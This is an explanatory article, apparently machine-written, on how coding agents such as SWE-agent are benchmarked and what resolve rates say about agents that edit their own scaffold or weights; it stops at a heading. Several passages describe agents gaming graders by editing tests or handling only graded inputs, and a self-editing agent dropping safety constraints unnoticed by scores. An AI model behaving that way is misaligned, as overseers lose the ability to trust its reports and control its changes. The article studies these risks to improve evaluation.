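# How coding agents such as SWE-agent are benchmarked, and what the scores say about self-modifying code

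## Coding agents, scaffolds and agents that edit their own code

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it read, edit and execute code without a person directing every step. Developers compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks where a program called the grader decides whether each attempt counts as solved. The usual score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks the agent solved. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the most widely used benchmarks, and *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) presented an early agent for attempting it.

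Some coding agents rewrite parts of their own code, and the people who run them also use benchmark scores to decide which changes to keep. How far a score can support that decision depends on what it measures.

### One bug, from report to repair

Django is a popular Python framework for building websites. Its code is stored in a repository, which, according to GitHub's *Repositories documentation*, holds a project's code, its other files and each file's revision history. This history makes benchmarks of this kind possible because anyone can use it to restore the project to its state just before a given repair.

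Someone who finds a fault in the project files an issue, a written report of the problem. Grosse's issue, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. Two Django classes check each username against a pattern. The pattern lists the permitted characters between a `^`, which marks the start of the name, and a `$`, which marks the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, so a name ending in a newline passes the check. Grosse proposed using the stricter markers `\A` and `\Z` instead.

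A patch is a set of line changes to a repository. The contributor who prepared Django's patch noticed that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this setting and kept the `^`. Django's source now has the corrected line in both classes:

```
- regex = r"^[\w.@+-]+$"
+ regex = r"^[\w.@+-]+\Z"
```

This human-written change is called the reference patch, or gold patch. The agent also submits its answer as a patch, which need not match the reference line for line.

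The repair has to pass unit tests, which are short programs that each run one piece of code and check the outcome. The Linux distribution Debian carries a copy of Django's tests for this part of the code, *test_validators.py*, in which one list of names must pass ("joe", "René") and another must raise an error. The second list includes "trailingnewline" followed by a newline. Django accepts that name under the old pattern, so the test fails until the new pattern is in place. Tests that go from failing to passing in this way are called fail-to-pass tests. Another test in the file checks that Django rejects the seven-character password "1234567" when the minimum is eight. A username repair should not change that behaviour, so a test like this can serve as a pass-to-pass test, which catches new breakage.

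All of this requires the right version of Python and of every library that Django depends on. Benchmarks therefore commonly run each attempt in a container, which Docker's *What is a container?* defines as an isolated process with all the files it needs. Every agent starts from the same state, and a mistaken command does little damage outside the container. Containers are less isolated than full virtual machines, because containers on the same machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system.

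Grosse's bug is a task in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people checked. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) uses it as a worked example and gives summaries, written by a language model, of how two agents handled it. Both agents made the same edit, using the `\A` and `\Z` that Grosse had suggested. System A wrote two test scripts that crashed because Django's settings were missing, then a third that tested the new pattern in isolation. It never ran Django's existing tests, and it left all three scripts in the repository. System B compared the old and new patterns, made the edit, ran 494 authentication tests, all of which passed, and left nothing behind.

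A grader that tests only usernames can't distinguish these two attempts. The difference shows up in the trajectory, the full record of an agent's actions and the outputs it received. System A's trajectory is almost 99,000 characters long for a two-line repair.

The issue can also make the task easier by suggesting how to fix the bug. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these suggestions matter by replacing them with plausible wrong ones in SWE-bench Verified issues, while keeping the factual description of the bug. On a sample of 200 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's resolve rate fell from 90.0% to 75.5%. An agent's success at repair therefore depends in part on whether the reporter's suggestions are correct.

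### The model and its scaffold

A language model on its own only turns text into text, so it cannot open a file. The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is everything around the model that makes it an agent. In a typical scaffold, a control program puts the issue and some instructions into the model's input, and the model replies with a command, such as a search for a file. The control program runs the command in the container, adds the output to the model's input and prompts it for the next command. This repeats until the model submits its patch or uses up its budget. The scaffold also determines smaller matters, such as how much of a long file the model sees at once and what happens after a malformed command.

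A repository benchmark cannot score a model without some kind of scaffold. Even the first SWE-bench experiments, in which models had no tools and wrote a patch in one go, used a search program to choose which files to show them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes evaluating an agent as evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

The scaffold can account for a large part of a coding agent's score. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 SWE-bench tasks. The model solved 11% of them with only a Linux command line, and 18% with SWE-agent's commands for searching, viewing and editing files. A difference between two published scores may therefore come from the scaffolds rather than the models. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who adjust a scaffold and see a benchmark score change by a few percentage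 points without knowing why.

A compact notation helps to keep the two parts separate. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as

A = (θ, Σ),

where θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. Σ is here just a name, not a sum. It has four components: prompts, memory, tools and control logic, the last of which covers such things as scheduling and safety constraints. A resolve rate belongs to the pair. It is a property of θ alone only when every agent in the comparison has the same Σ.

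Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude the temporary state of a task in progress from A. System A's run showed that its scripts would not work without Django's settings. In an ordinary benchmark run, that information stays in the model's input only until the task ends, and the next task starts with the same θ and Σ.

### From single functions to whole repositories

Earlier coding benchmarks were much easier than SWE-bench. HumanEval, from 2021, consists mostly of self-contained problems that a few lines of code can solve, so a model needs no repository and hardly any scaffold. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects. The average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines outside its tests, and the average reference patch touches 33 lines. Most of the work became finding the right lines, and the best model they tested in 2023, Claude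 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. SWE-agent's results a year later show the difference in difficulty more clearly, because the agent and model are the same on both kinds of task. With GPT-4 Turbo, it repaired 87.7% of the short Python functions in HumanEvalFix, a debugging benchmark based on HumanEval, and resolved 12.5% of the issues in SWE-bench. Agents have since closed most of that gap. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.0% on SWE-bench Verified and, in the September 2026 tests by Wu and colleagues, 71.0% on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with longer tasks.

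### Three meanings of self-coding

People use "self-coding" and similar words for three activities that share little except that a machine writes the code. The Django bug can illustrate all three.

An agent that writes code for someone else does not change itself. When it repairs the username pattern, Django changes, but θ and Σ stay the same. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction even to impressive systems. It classes AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, as a solver of tasks because AlphaEvolve improves the program it is working on, not itself.

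An agent may edit its own scaffold (Σ) while the model's weights (θ) stay fixed. For example, after the Django repair the agent might add a line to its standing instructions, "check whether `$` lets a newline through", or write a tool that finds and runs the relevant test file. It would then start its next task as a different agent with the same weights. Such changes are quick and fairly easy to undo, and they dominate current research. Of the 75 methods from 2026 in Zhou and colleagues' catalogue, 69 mainly change some part of the scaffold and six mainly change the weights.

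Finally, an agent may build or train the next model, so that θ changes, with or without a change in Σ. In the milder form, the agent's own attempts become training data, with test results as the reward, and a separate training procedure adjusts the weights. In the stronger form, the agent writes the training code, chooses the data and runs the experiments that produce its successor. The mathematician I. J. Good imagined something close to this in the 1960s, when he wrote of machines that design more capable machines. Training takes far more computation than editing a prompt, and it affects everything the model does.

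A self-modifying agent changes its own scaffold (Σ) or weights (θ) to produce later versions of itself. SWE-agent, as Yang and colleagues published it, does not do this; it writes code for someone else. People improved its scaffold during development, which a self-modifying agent would have to do itself. They read through the model's behaviour on a few development tasks, looked for places where it struggled, redesigned the commands and then searched over the remaining settings. They kept the weights fixed throughout.

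### From repairing other people's code to changing one's own

SWE-agent's benchmark therefore bears on self-modification only through an inference: that skill at repairing other people's code carries over to changing one's own.

The inference is worth taking seriously because a scaffold is ordinary software. It has bugs and is kept in a repository, and an agent can search, edit and run it with the same commands it uses on Django. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues describe code as both the product of an agent's work and part of the system that does the work. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that relies on this overlap to edit its own source code, using benchmark scores to decide which new versions to keep.

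Its name refers to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine changes its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected future reward. Developers have no practical way to supply such a proof for a program whose behaviour depends on a large language model, so they use a benchmark score instead, which is evidence about a sample of tasks.

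The two jobs also differ in ways that could invalidate the inference. A benchmark task comes with a description of the fault, and sometimes with the remedy. With an agent's own scaffold, the agent or its developers must first work out from past failures what is wrong. The username tests also examine just two classes, whereas a new standing instruction can affect every later task. An agent that concluded from its success with Django that it should always replace `$` with `\Z` would break patterns that are meant to match at the end of every line. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that a successful patch does not validate a reusable rule drawn from it. They also report that CTIM-Rover, which gave an existing repair agent memories from earlier tasks, did no better than the agent without them, probably because some of the memories were distracting.

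SWE-bench scores are even weaker evidence that an agent can train its successor. Training a model involves writing code, but it also involves choosing data and interpreting experimental results. SWE-bench tasks are repairs to a repository, so they don't test either of those skills.

Direct evidence would come from comparing versions of an agent with and without the change, on the same budget and on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in producing or choosing the change. A single resolve rate, however high, describes only one version. Even the comparison would cover only the behaviour that the grader checks. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, safety constraints are part of the control logic and so part of Σ, which a scaffold-editing agent rewrites. An edit that removed a constraint without changing the resolve rate would look harmless by that measure. The open questions are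 whether skill at repairing other people's code carries over to changing one's own, and whether an agent that passes the tests after such a change is still as reliable and safe as before.

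## How benchmark tasks are made, and what each suite asks of an agent

A resolve rate describes an agent's performance on one set of tasks, so the way developers make those tasks limits what the score can show. The tasks in SWE-bench began as pull requests, in which a contributor proposes a change to a project and its maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code. A pull request that fixes a bug often contains everything a benchmark task needs: a link to the issue, the corrected code and new tests for it.

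### From pull request to task

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They preferred popular projects because those tend to be better maintained and tested. Two automatic filters then removed nearly all the pull requests.

The first filter used only the project's records. It kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Changes to the test files suggest that the contributor wrote a test for the repair.

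The second filter ran each remaining pull request's new tests on the project as it stood before the change, then added the repair and ran them again. It kept a pull request as a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. It discarded any that caused installation or runtime errors. The filters left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original collection.

The two runs also supply the grader's tests. Tasks have 9.1 fail-to-pass tests on average, but a few extreme cases raise the average (one task has 1,633), and 60% of tasks have just one. The median task also has 51 pass-to-pass tests. The grader applies the agent's patch to the repository and runs both sets of tests. The attempt counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test passes.

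This procedure needs very little human labour, which is why it could produce thousands of tasks. But it leaves out any repair that nobody wrote a test for, and it requires that a person has already solved the problem. An agent that edits its own scaffold usually has no finished repair to compare its work with and no existing test that fails until the edit is right.

### What the agent sees and what stays hidden

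Another Django task, number 11451, shows how much the agent has to work out. The issue's title reads "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The `authenticate` method checks a user's name and password. When a program called it without a username, Django still searched the database for a user with no name. The reference patch adds two lines that end the check early:

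```
+ if username is None or password is None:
+     return
```

The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent does not see the tests that will decide the result. The reference patch is also hidden. The agent can read and run the tests that were already in the repository, but not the contributor's new ones.

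The old tests give little guidance here. A login without a username fails both before and after the repair, so a test that only checked for a failed login would pass on the faulty code. The hidden test has to check whether Django queried the database. The two new lines must also go in the right place. Some websites identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address, and the method looks for that value just above the new lines. An agent that placed the check any earlier could lock out legitimate users of those sites. The pass-to-pass tests would catch this mistake only if Django's developers had already written a test for such logins.

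The issue's title names the method, but many issues give no such clue. To find out how much knowing the location matters, Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the reference patch had edited. It resolved 4.8% of the issues, compared with 1.96% when a search program chose the files. Cutting those files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side raised the figure only to 5.9%. In 2023, models failed at most repairs even when they were given the code to edit.

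### The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

Automatic filters can show that a test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, but not that the issue gives an agent enough information to pass the test. OpenAI found three kinds of fault in the original tasks. Some tests were so specific that they rejected correct repairs. Some issues could reasonably be read in several ways, but the tests accepted only one. Some tests could fail because of the environment, such as a different version of Python.

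In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers judging each task independently. The 500 tasks kept after the review became SWE-bench Verified. They all come from the original benchmark, so they are still based on published repairs to the same group of Python projects.

SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure for new models. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it that month because an audit had found many remaining faulty tests and signs that models had memorised answers. Claude Opus 4.8 now scores 90.0%. Few unsolved tasks remain, and some of those are faulty, so the scores no longer separate the strongest agents.

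### Longer tasks and newer tasks

SWE-bench Pro was designed to fix two weaknesses of earlier benchmarks: the tasks were short, and anyone could look up the answers. Its tasks come from past feature changes in public and private repositories. The agent has to add a feature so that new tests pass, without breaking what already worked. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks as resembling work inside companies and reports that the benchmark has a public, a held-out and a commercial set. Developers usually report results on the public set of 731 tasks.

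Frontier models' scores on that set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026. The article withdrew OpenAI's earlier recommendation of the benchmark because an audit had estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, Artificial Analysis had dropped its selection of SWE-bench Pro tasks from its independent ranking of coding agents, as its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* documents.

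Better agents surely account for part of that 57-point rise, but it is hard to tell how much from the public set alone, because models may have trained on its repositories. Results on the private repositories would be more informative, since developers are much less likely to have had access to that code for training.

SWE-bench-Live addresses the same problem by continuously collecting new tasks, so that developers can test a model on issues more recent than its training data. Jimenez and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that this was possible because their filters could run on almost any Python project. But the task set keeps changing, so if two agents take the benchmark six months apart, some of the difference between their scores may come from the tasks, unless someone runs the older agent again. Collecting new tasks also doesn't fix overly strict tests, as long as those tests still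 come from contributors who were checking one particular repair.

### Work at the command line

All SWE-bench tasks require a patch to a repository. Terminal-Bench covers other command-line work and accepts many other kinds of result. Its first version, from May 2025, had 80 tasks, which according to its announcement included configuring networks, analysing data and dealing with security flaws. Each task has its own container, tests and a human-checked solution. Recent versions grade database snapshots, formal proofs, engineering drawings and musical scores. Some tasks involve training models, so Terminal-Bench comes closer than SWE-bench to the work of an agent that builds its own successor.

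In one current task, the agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The part decides whether two networks have the same structure. The grader first checks the replacement's answers against those of NetworkX on many kinds of network. It then times both programs on pairs of networks with 300 points each, and the replacement must be at least 5,000 times as fast on average. The instructions state all of this. This precise target makes the result easy to check, but the task does not test whether the agent could have worked out the requirements itself.

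People write Terminal-Bench tasks specially for the benchmark and submit them for review. For version 3.0, the team used human reviewers and language-model judges, and also did trial runs with a strong agent, with the known solution and with an agent that tries to cheat. The grader runs in a separate container from the agent, which blocks many ways of tampering with the result. The team can also keep the agent's output and regrade it if they later find a fault in the tests.

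Such faults have been common. Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and most of the agents compared then scored higher. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists three releases between May and August 2026: the repaired version 2.1, then 3.0 with 74 new tasks, then 4.0 with 66. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks. Every recent model had solved two of them on all five attempts, models refused to do two others, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The team also set a uniform limit of eight hours per task because timeouts had been adding noise to the scores.

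Anyone who wants current scores must now rerun the agents when the first digit of the version number changes, but only the grader when the second does. Version 4.1 therefore keeps the 66 tasks of version 4.0. Artificial Analysis, which adopted version 4.1 in November 2026, reports that the new graders are more reliable and harder to trick.

An agent's score can fall sharply between versions of a benchmark even when the agent has not changed. Claude Fable 5 solved 83.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 and 33.8% in version 3.0. The ranking of agents can also change. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) includes a table from September 2026 in which the company's own model, SWE-2, scored 92.8% on version 2.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9%. On version 4, SWE-2 solved 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%. The older version had become too easy to show a large difference between the two. Anyone tracking an agent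 through a long series of self-modifications therefore has to use one version throughout or retest the earlier agents on the new one.

Agents are already improving on the harder tasks. At the start of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (64.1%).

### Code that a maintainer would merge

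A patch can pass every test and still be unwelcome, for example because it duplicates an existing function. FrontierCode tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge the agent's work. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 experienced open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and spent about 40 hours on each. The grader combines hidden tests with a rubric, a list of criteria that the maintainer wrote for that task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the rubric covers whether the patch behaves correctly, breaks anything that worked before, is tidy and follows the project's conventions.

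Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, describes a larger and stricter version with 132 private tasks. Compared with version 1.1, the average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria, which a solution must meet to earn any credit. Some criteria test thoroughness. If the issue reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should find and fix both. The instructions deliberately omit this, unlike those in suites such as Terminal-Bench, which state their requirements explicitly.

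The reviewers also looked for mistakes in the reference solutions. In 80% of the tasks, the reference now differs from the change the project originally merged. In one case, an automated audit found a security vulnerability in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. SWE-bench treats the merged change as correct, so its filters could not have detected such a problem.

A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. Any other solution scores between 70% and 100%, depending on the remaining criteria, according to Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tasks. The average score is therefore not a resolve rate. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, so it met all the blocking criteria in between 45.5% and 65% of its attempts.

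| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

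All eight models did worse on the new version, but the two leaders lost about ten points each and the others about 19 to 27. Cognition has a stake in the ranking, since it sells coding agents and trains SWE-2, but SWE-2 fell from third place among these eight to sixth on the new version. A more serious limitation is that outsiders cannot inspect the tasks. Keeping them private protects the answers, but others must then largely take the quality of the rubrics on trust.

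### Tasks written by engineers who know the code

ExpertCrowd-SWE, from November 2026, also has people write its tasks, and it tests its graders more thoroughly. It comes from Toptal, which supplies freelance engineers. Vrdoljak and colleagues wanted tasks whose solutions no model could have seen. They also wanted the tasks to be hard enough to separate the best agents, because four leading models had finished within 0.9 percentage points of one another on DeepSWE, an earlier benchmark of original tasks.

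Each task author chose a codebase they knew well and wrote a ticket requesting a change. They could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public, or any code belonging to an employer or client. A reviewer had to approve the ticket and a grading plan before the author built anything. The author then wrote the reference solution and a grader, and ran Claude Opus 5 on the task five times. A senior engineer checked every finished task. Thirty-nine engineers took part, and 17 of them wrote the final 100 tasks.

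ExpertCrowd-SWE's tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages. The median ticket has 148 words, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines in four or five files. SWE-bench issues are longer, averaging 195 words, but their reference patches change only 33 lines on average. An agent on ExpertCrowd-SWE must therefore infer much more of the design from the repository. Task writers could make a task hard by relying on the project's unwritten conventions, provided that an agent could discover them in the code, but not by withholding a necessary fact.

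The agent works offline and cannot read the reference solution, the grader or any later history of the project. The grader checks a list of criteria, ten in the median task, mostly by running the changed program and observing what it does. Language models judge some criteria in ten of the tasks, which amounts to less than 1% of the benchmark's total weight. Each criterion i receives a score cᵢ between 0 and 1 and has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The agent's points are then

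P = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ.

Two further rules, blockers and gates, can lower the score. If a solution fails a criterion marked as a blocker, its score cannot exceed a cap the author sets. With a cap of 0.60, a solution that earned P = 0.85 but failed a blocker would score 0.60. A gate is a condition such as "the agent left the existing tests untouched". Meeting it earns no points, but failing it reduces the score to zero.

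Before accepting a task, the build system runs its grader on three versions of the repository. The reference solution must score exactly 1. The untouched repository must score 0, and so must a version in which only a comment has changed. Nearly half of the tasks add control patches, extra solutions written to test the grader:

- In 35 tasks, the grader must accept a correct solution that differs from the reference.
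- In 30 tasks, it must reject a patch that cheats, for instance by editing the tests or by handling only the inputs that the grader uses.
- In 42 tasks, it must give a low score to a lazy patch that does little or nothing.

The main problem with tests taken from a pull request is that their author wrote them to check a single patch, and the alternative solutions address this. For the other 65 tasks, the only evidence that the grader accepts correct work is its acceptance of the reference solution and the senior engineer's opinion.

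The build check requires an untouched repository to fail every criterion. Since that repository normally passes its own old tests, a plain pass-to-pass regression test cannot be a criterion. The task's author has to make it a gate or build it into a criterion that also requires the new behaviour. Only 14 of the 100 tasks have gates, so in the other 86 the protection against new breakage depends on how the author worded the criteria.

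Vrdoljak and colleagues tested seven models between 1 and 10 October 2026, with five runs per task. The total was 3,495 runs rather than 3,500 because Gemini 3.8 Flash had no valid run on one task. All models used the same platform's scaffold, but each had the kind of tools its developer had trained it to use. In the table, "full credit" means a score of exactly 1, the nearest equivalent to resolving a SWE-bench task.

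| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit on all five runs | Median steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 | 127 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 | 166 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 | 137 |
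| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 | 160 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 | 73 |

Claude Opus 5.5 earned two thirds of the available credit on average but fully solved a task in only about a quarter of its runs. The rate of full solutions is closer to what matters for someone who wants to merge the result. Partial credit is more useful for comparing weaker models, because four of them have full-solution rates between 1% and 4%.

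The difference between the top two scores is too small to establish which model is better, and it depends partly on how unfinished runs were handled. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any run that reached the 1,000-step limit or the output-length limit. This happened in 27 runs by Claude Opus 5.5, 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash, two by Grok 4.6 and none by GPT-6 Astra. If Claude Opus 5.5's 27 discarded runs had counted as additional zeros, its average would have been about 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra's. In its own index, Artificial Analysis gives a zero to any attempt that exceeds the time limit.

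The two leading models also succeed on different tasks. Their average scores differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more tasks in at least one run, while GPT-6 Astra was more consistent and used about a fifth as many steps. On a few tasks, every model scored poorly. All seven scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on one that required a new export format for a compiler called CirC. There was no task on which every model earned full credit in every run.

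Blockers capped the score in 274 runs, and gates reduced it to zero in 80. The clearest example is a task from Asynq, a library for running background jobs, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5's overall score would have been 3.7 points higher, the largest gain of any model. So even the strongest agent regularly produces changes that meet many of the criteria but break a condition a maintainer would insist on. In an agent's own scaffold, such a condition might limit which files the agent may edit.

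Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks because they are hard for current models, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents succeed at everyday programming. The team released 24 tasks and withheld the other 76, so outsiders can inspect some of them while most of the answers remain unpublished.

The main suites compare as follows.

| Suite | Source of tasks | What the grader checks | What it leaves out |
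|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Merged pull requests in 12 Python projects | The contributor's new tests and the project's older ones | Repairs without tests; other languages; quality of the code |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 SWE-bench tasks that passed expert review | The same tests | The same, and tasks that reviewers found unfair |
| SWE-bench Pro | Feature changes in public and private repositories | New tests and existing functions | Quality beyond the tests |
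| SWE-bench-Live | Recent issues, collected continuously | Tests from the original repair | A fixed task set for comparisons over time |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 tasks that contributors wrote and reviewers checked | The files or programs the agent produces | Requirements that the agent must infer; ease of maintenance |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 tasks by maintainers, in their own projects | Tests and a rubric for whether the change is fit to merge | Public inspection of the tasks |
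| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 tasks by engineers who know the code | Weighted criteria, with blockers and gates | Tasks of ordinary difficulty; a separate regression check in most tasks |

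## How SWE-agent works through a task, and how much the scaffold changes the score

Yang and colleagues published SWE-agent's full scaffold and measured how the score changed when they altered one part at a time.

### From issue text to submitted patch

At the start of an attempt, SWE-agent gives the model a description of the available commands, an example trajectory of a successful repair, the issue to fix, and some advice on strategy. At each step the model writes a short piece of reasoning, which Yang and colleagues call a thought, followed by one command. If the command prints nothing, SWE-agent adds a sentence to the model's input confirming that the command ran.

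In 156 of its 286 successful attempts on SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo began by writing and running a script to reproduce the bug. It then had to find the faulty code. The command `find_file` looks for a file by name, `search_dir` looks for text anywhere in a folder, and `search_file` looks for text in a single file. Each command lists its matches, but if there are more than 50, SWE-agent shows none of them and suggests a narrower search.

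The `open` command displays a file through a 100-line window, which the model can scroll or move to a particular line. In one attempt on SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the model opened a 3,093-line file at the part that classifies equations. The viewer numbered each line and showed how many lines were above and below the window. The model generated a thought that the code needed to check whether all the powers were the same, followed by a command beginning with `edit 404:407`, which replaces lines 404 to 407 with new text. SWE-agent displays the changed code after an edit, so the model doesn't need another command to see it.

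SWE-agent also checks each edit with a linter, a program that looks for errors in code without running it. If the edit introduces a syntax error, wrong indentation or an undefined name, SWE-agent undoes it and shows the model the error, the edited code and the original code. SWE-agent undid at least one edit in 51.7% of attempts. The check can also block sensible edits. For example, when removing an input from a function, the model cannot delete it from the function's first line while the code below still uses it, because the linter would report an undefined name.

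After an edit, the model usually reruns its script, and it may edit and test several times. To finish, it enters `submit`, and SWE-agent turns all the edits into a patch.

SWE-agent keeps the output of the last five steps in full and reduces each earlier output to one line, so that old search results and outdated copies of files don't fill up the model's input. It keeps the earlier thoughts and commands, which give the model a record of what it has tried.

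Each attempt has a $4 budget, and if it runs out, SWE-agent submits whatever edits it has made. Successful attempts took a median of 12 steps and $1.21, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21 steps and $2.52. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent submitted before the budget ran out on 93% of the tasks it solved, compared with 69% of all tasks. Yang and colleagues therefore doubted that a larger budget would help much.

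### The argument for an interface designed for models

The agent-computer interface is the layer between the model and the computer. It consists of the commands the model can use, the format in which it sees their output, and the rules for trimming the history. Yang and colleagues argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and need interfaces designed for them. A person can skim past irrelevant output, but a model has to process all of it, and irrelevant text can make its work worse. The standard Linux shell has other drawbacks for a model, because many of its commands have dozens of options and its editing commands often don't show whether an edit worked.

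SWE-agent's interface uses simple commands that do a lot in one step, keeps feedback short and catches common mistakes early. In 2024, SWE-agent resolved 12.5% of the full SWE-bench, more than three times the best earlier result of 3.8%. The interface also worked with Claude 3 Opus, a model it was not designed around, which resolved 10.5% of SWE-bench.

To find out which features mattered, Yang and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed or changed one part of the system and measured the effect. They used GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench.

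| Version of the interface | Resolve rate | Points below full SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% | – |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | 1.7 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | 2.3 |
| No linter check on edits | 15.0% | 3.0 |
| Old output kept in full | 15.0% | 3.0 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | 3.7 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | 5.3 |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% | 6.0 |
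| No edit command | 10.3% | 7.7 |
| Plain shell, with a demonstration | 11.0% | 7.0 |
| Plain shell, no demonstration | 7.3% | 10.7 |

The rows do not show what each feature would add to a plain shell on its own. Removing just the edit command lowered the score more than replacing the whole interface with a shell, so the features must depend on one another. The edit command, for instance, needs the line numbers that the viewer displays. Some differences are also tiny. The demonstration changed the number of tasks solved by only five out of 300.

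The comparison of search tools is the best evidence for the interface argument. Showing one match at a time, as a text editor does for people, worked worse than having no search commands at all. The model tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window.

SWE-agent scores 7.0 points higher than the shell when both get a demonstration, and 9.0 points higher when neither does. Yang and colleagues report an advantage of 10.7 points, which comes from giving a demonstration to SWE-agent but not to the shell.

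### A hundred lines and a shell

The SWE-agent team later built mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, compared with nearly 7,000 in SWE-agent. It gives the model only a shell, with no special viewer, editor or search commands, and it doesn't trim old output. In 2025 it resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had reported about 70% for the same model in a scaffold it never released.

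That result alone does not show that the special commands no longer mattered, because SWE-agent might have scored higher with the same model. Liu and Han (2026) ran a more direct test in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They removed its file-editing tools and ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that reviewers had judged would take a person the longest. The number of solved tasks differed by at most one from the unmodified runs. Removing the shell instead made just as little difference.

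Without SWE-agent's edit command, GPT-4 Turbo had solved about two fifths fewer tasks. A drop that large would have been obvious even on 45 tasks, but a drop of two or three tasks would not. A larger component study, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), had similar results. According to Liu and Han's summary, capable models did as well with only a shell as with a full set of tools, and at lower cost.

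The special commands therefore seem to have compensated for weaknesses that models have largely overcome since developers began training them specifically as coding agents. The argument that the interface should allow for the model's limited input has held up better. An attempt in mini-SWE-agent ends when the history no longer fits in the model's input. In one run with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, 11 of 45 attempts ended this way, compared with at most one in scaffolds that condense the history. The model also failed most of those 11 tasks in the other scaffolds, so the effect on the score was modest. But Liu and Han also cite an experiment by Lewis in which managing the history better nearly doubled a small model's score when its input could hold only 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

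### Live-SWE-agent writes its own tools

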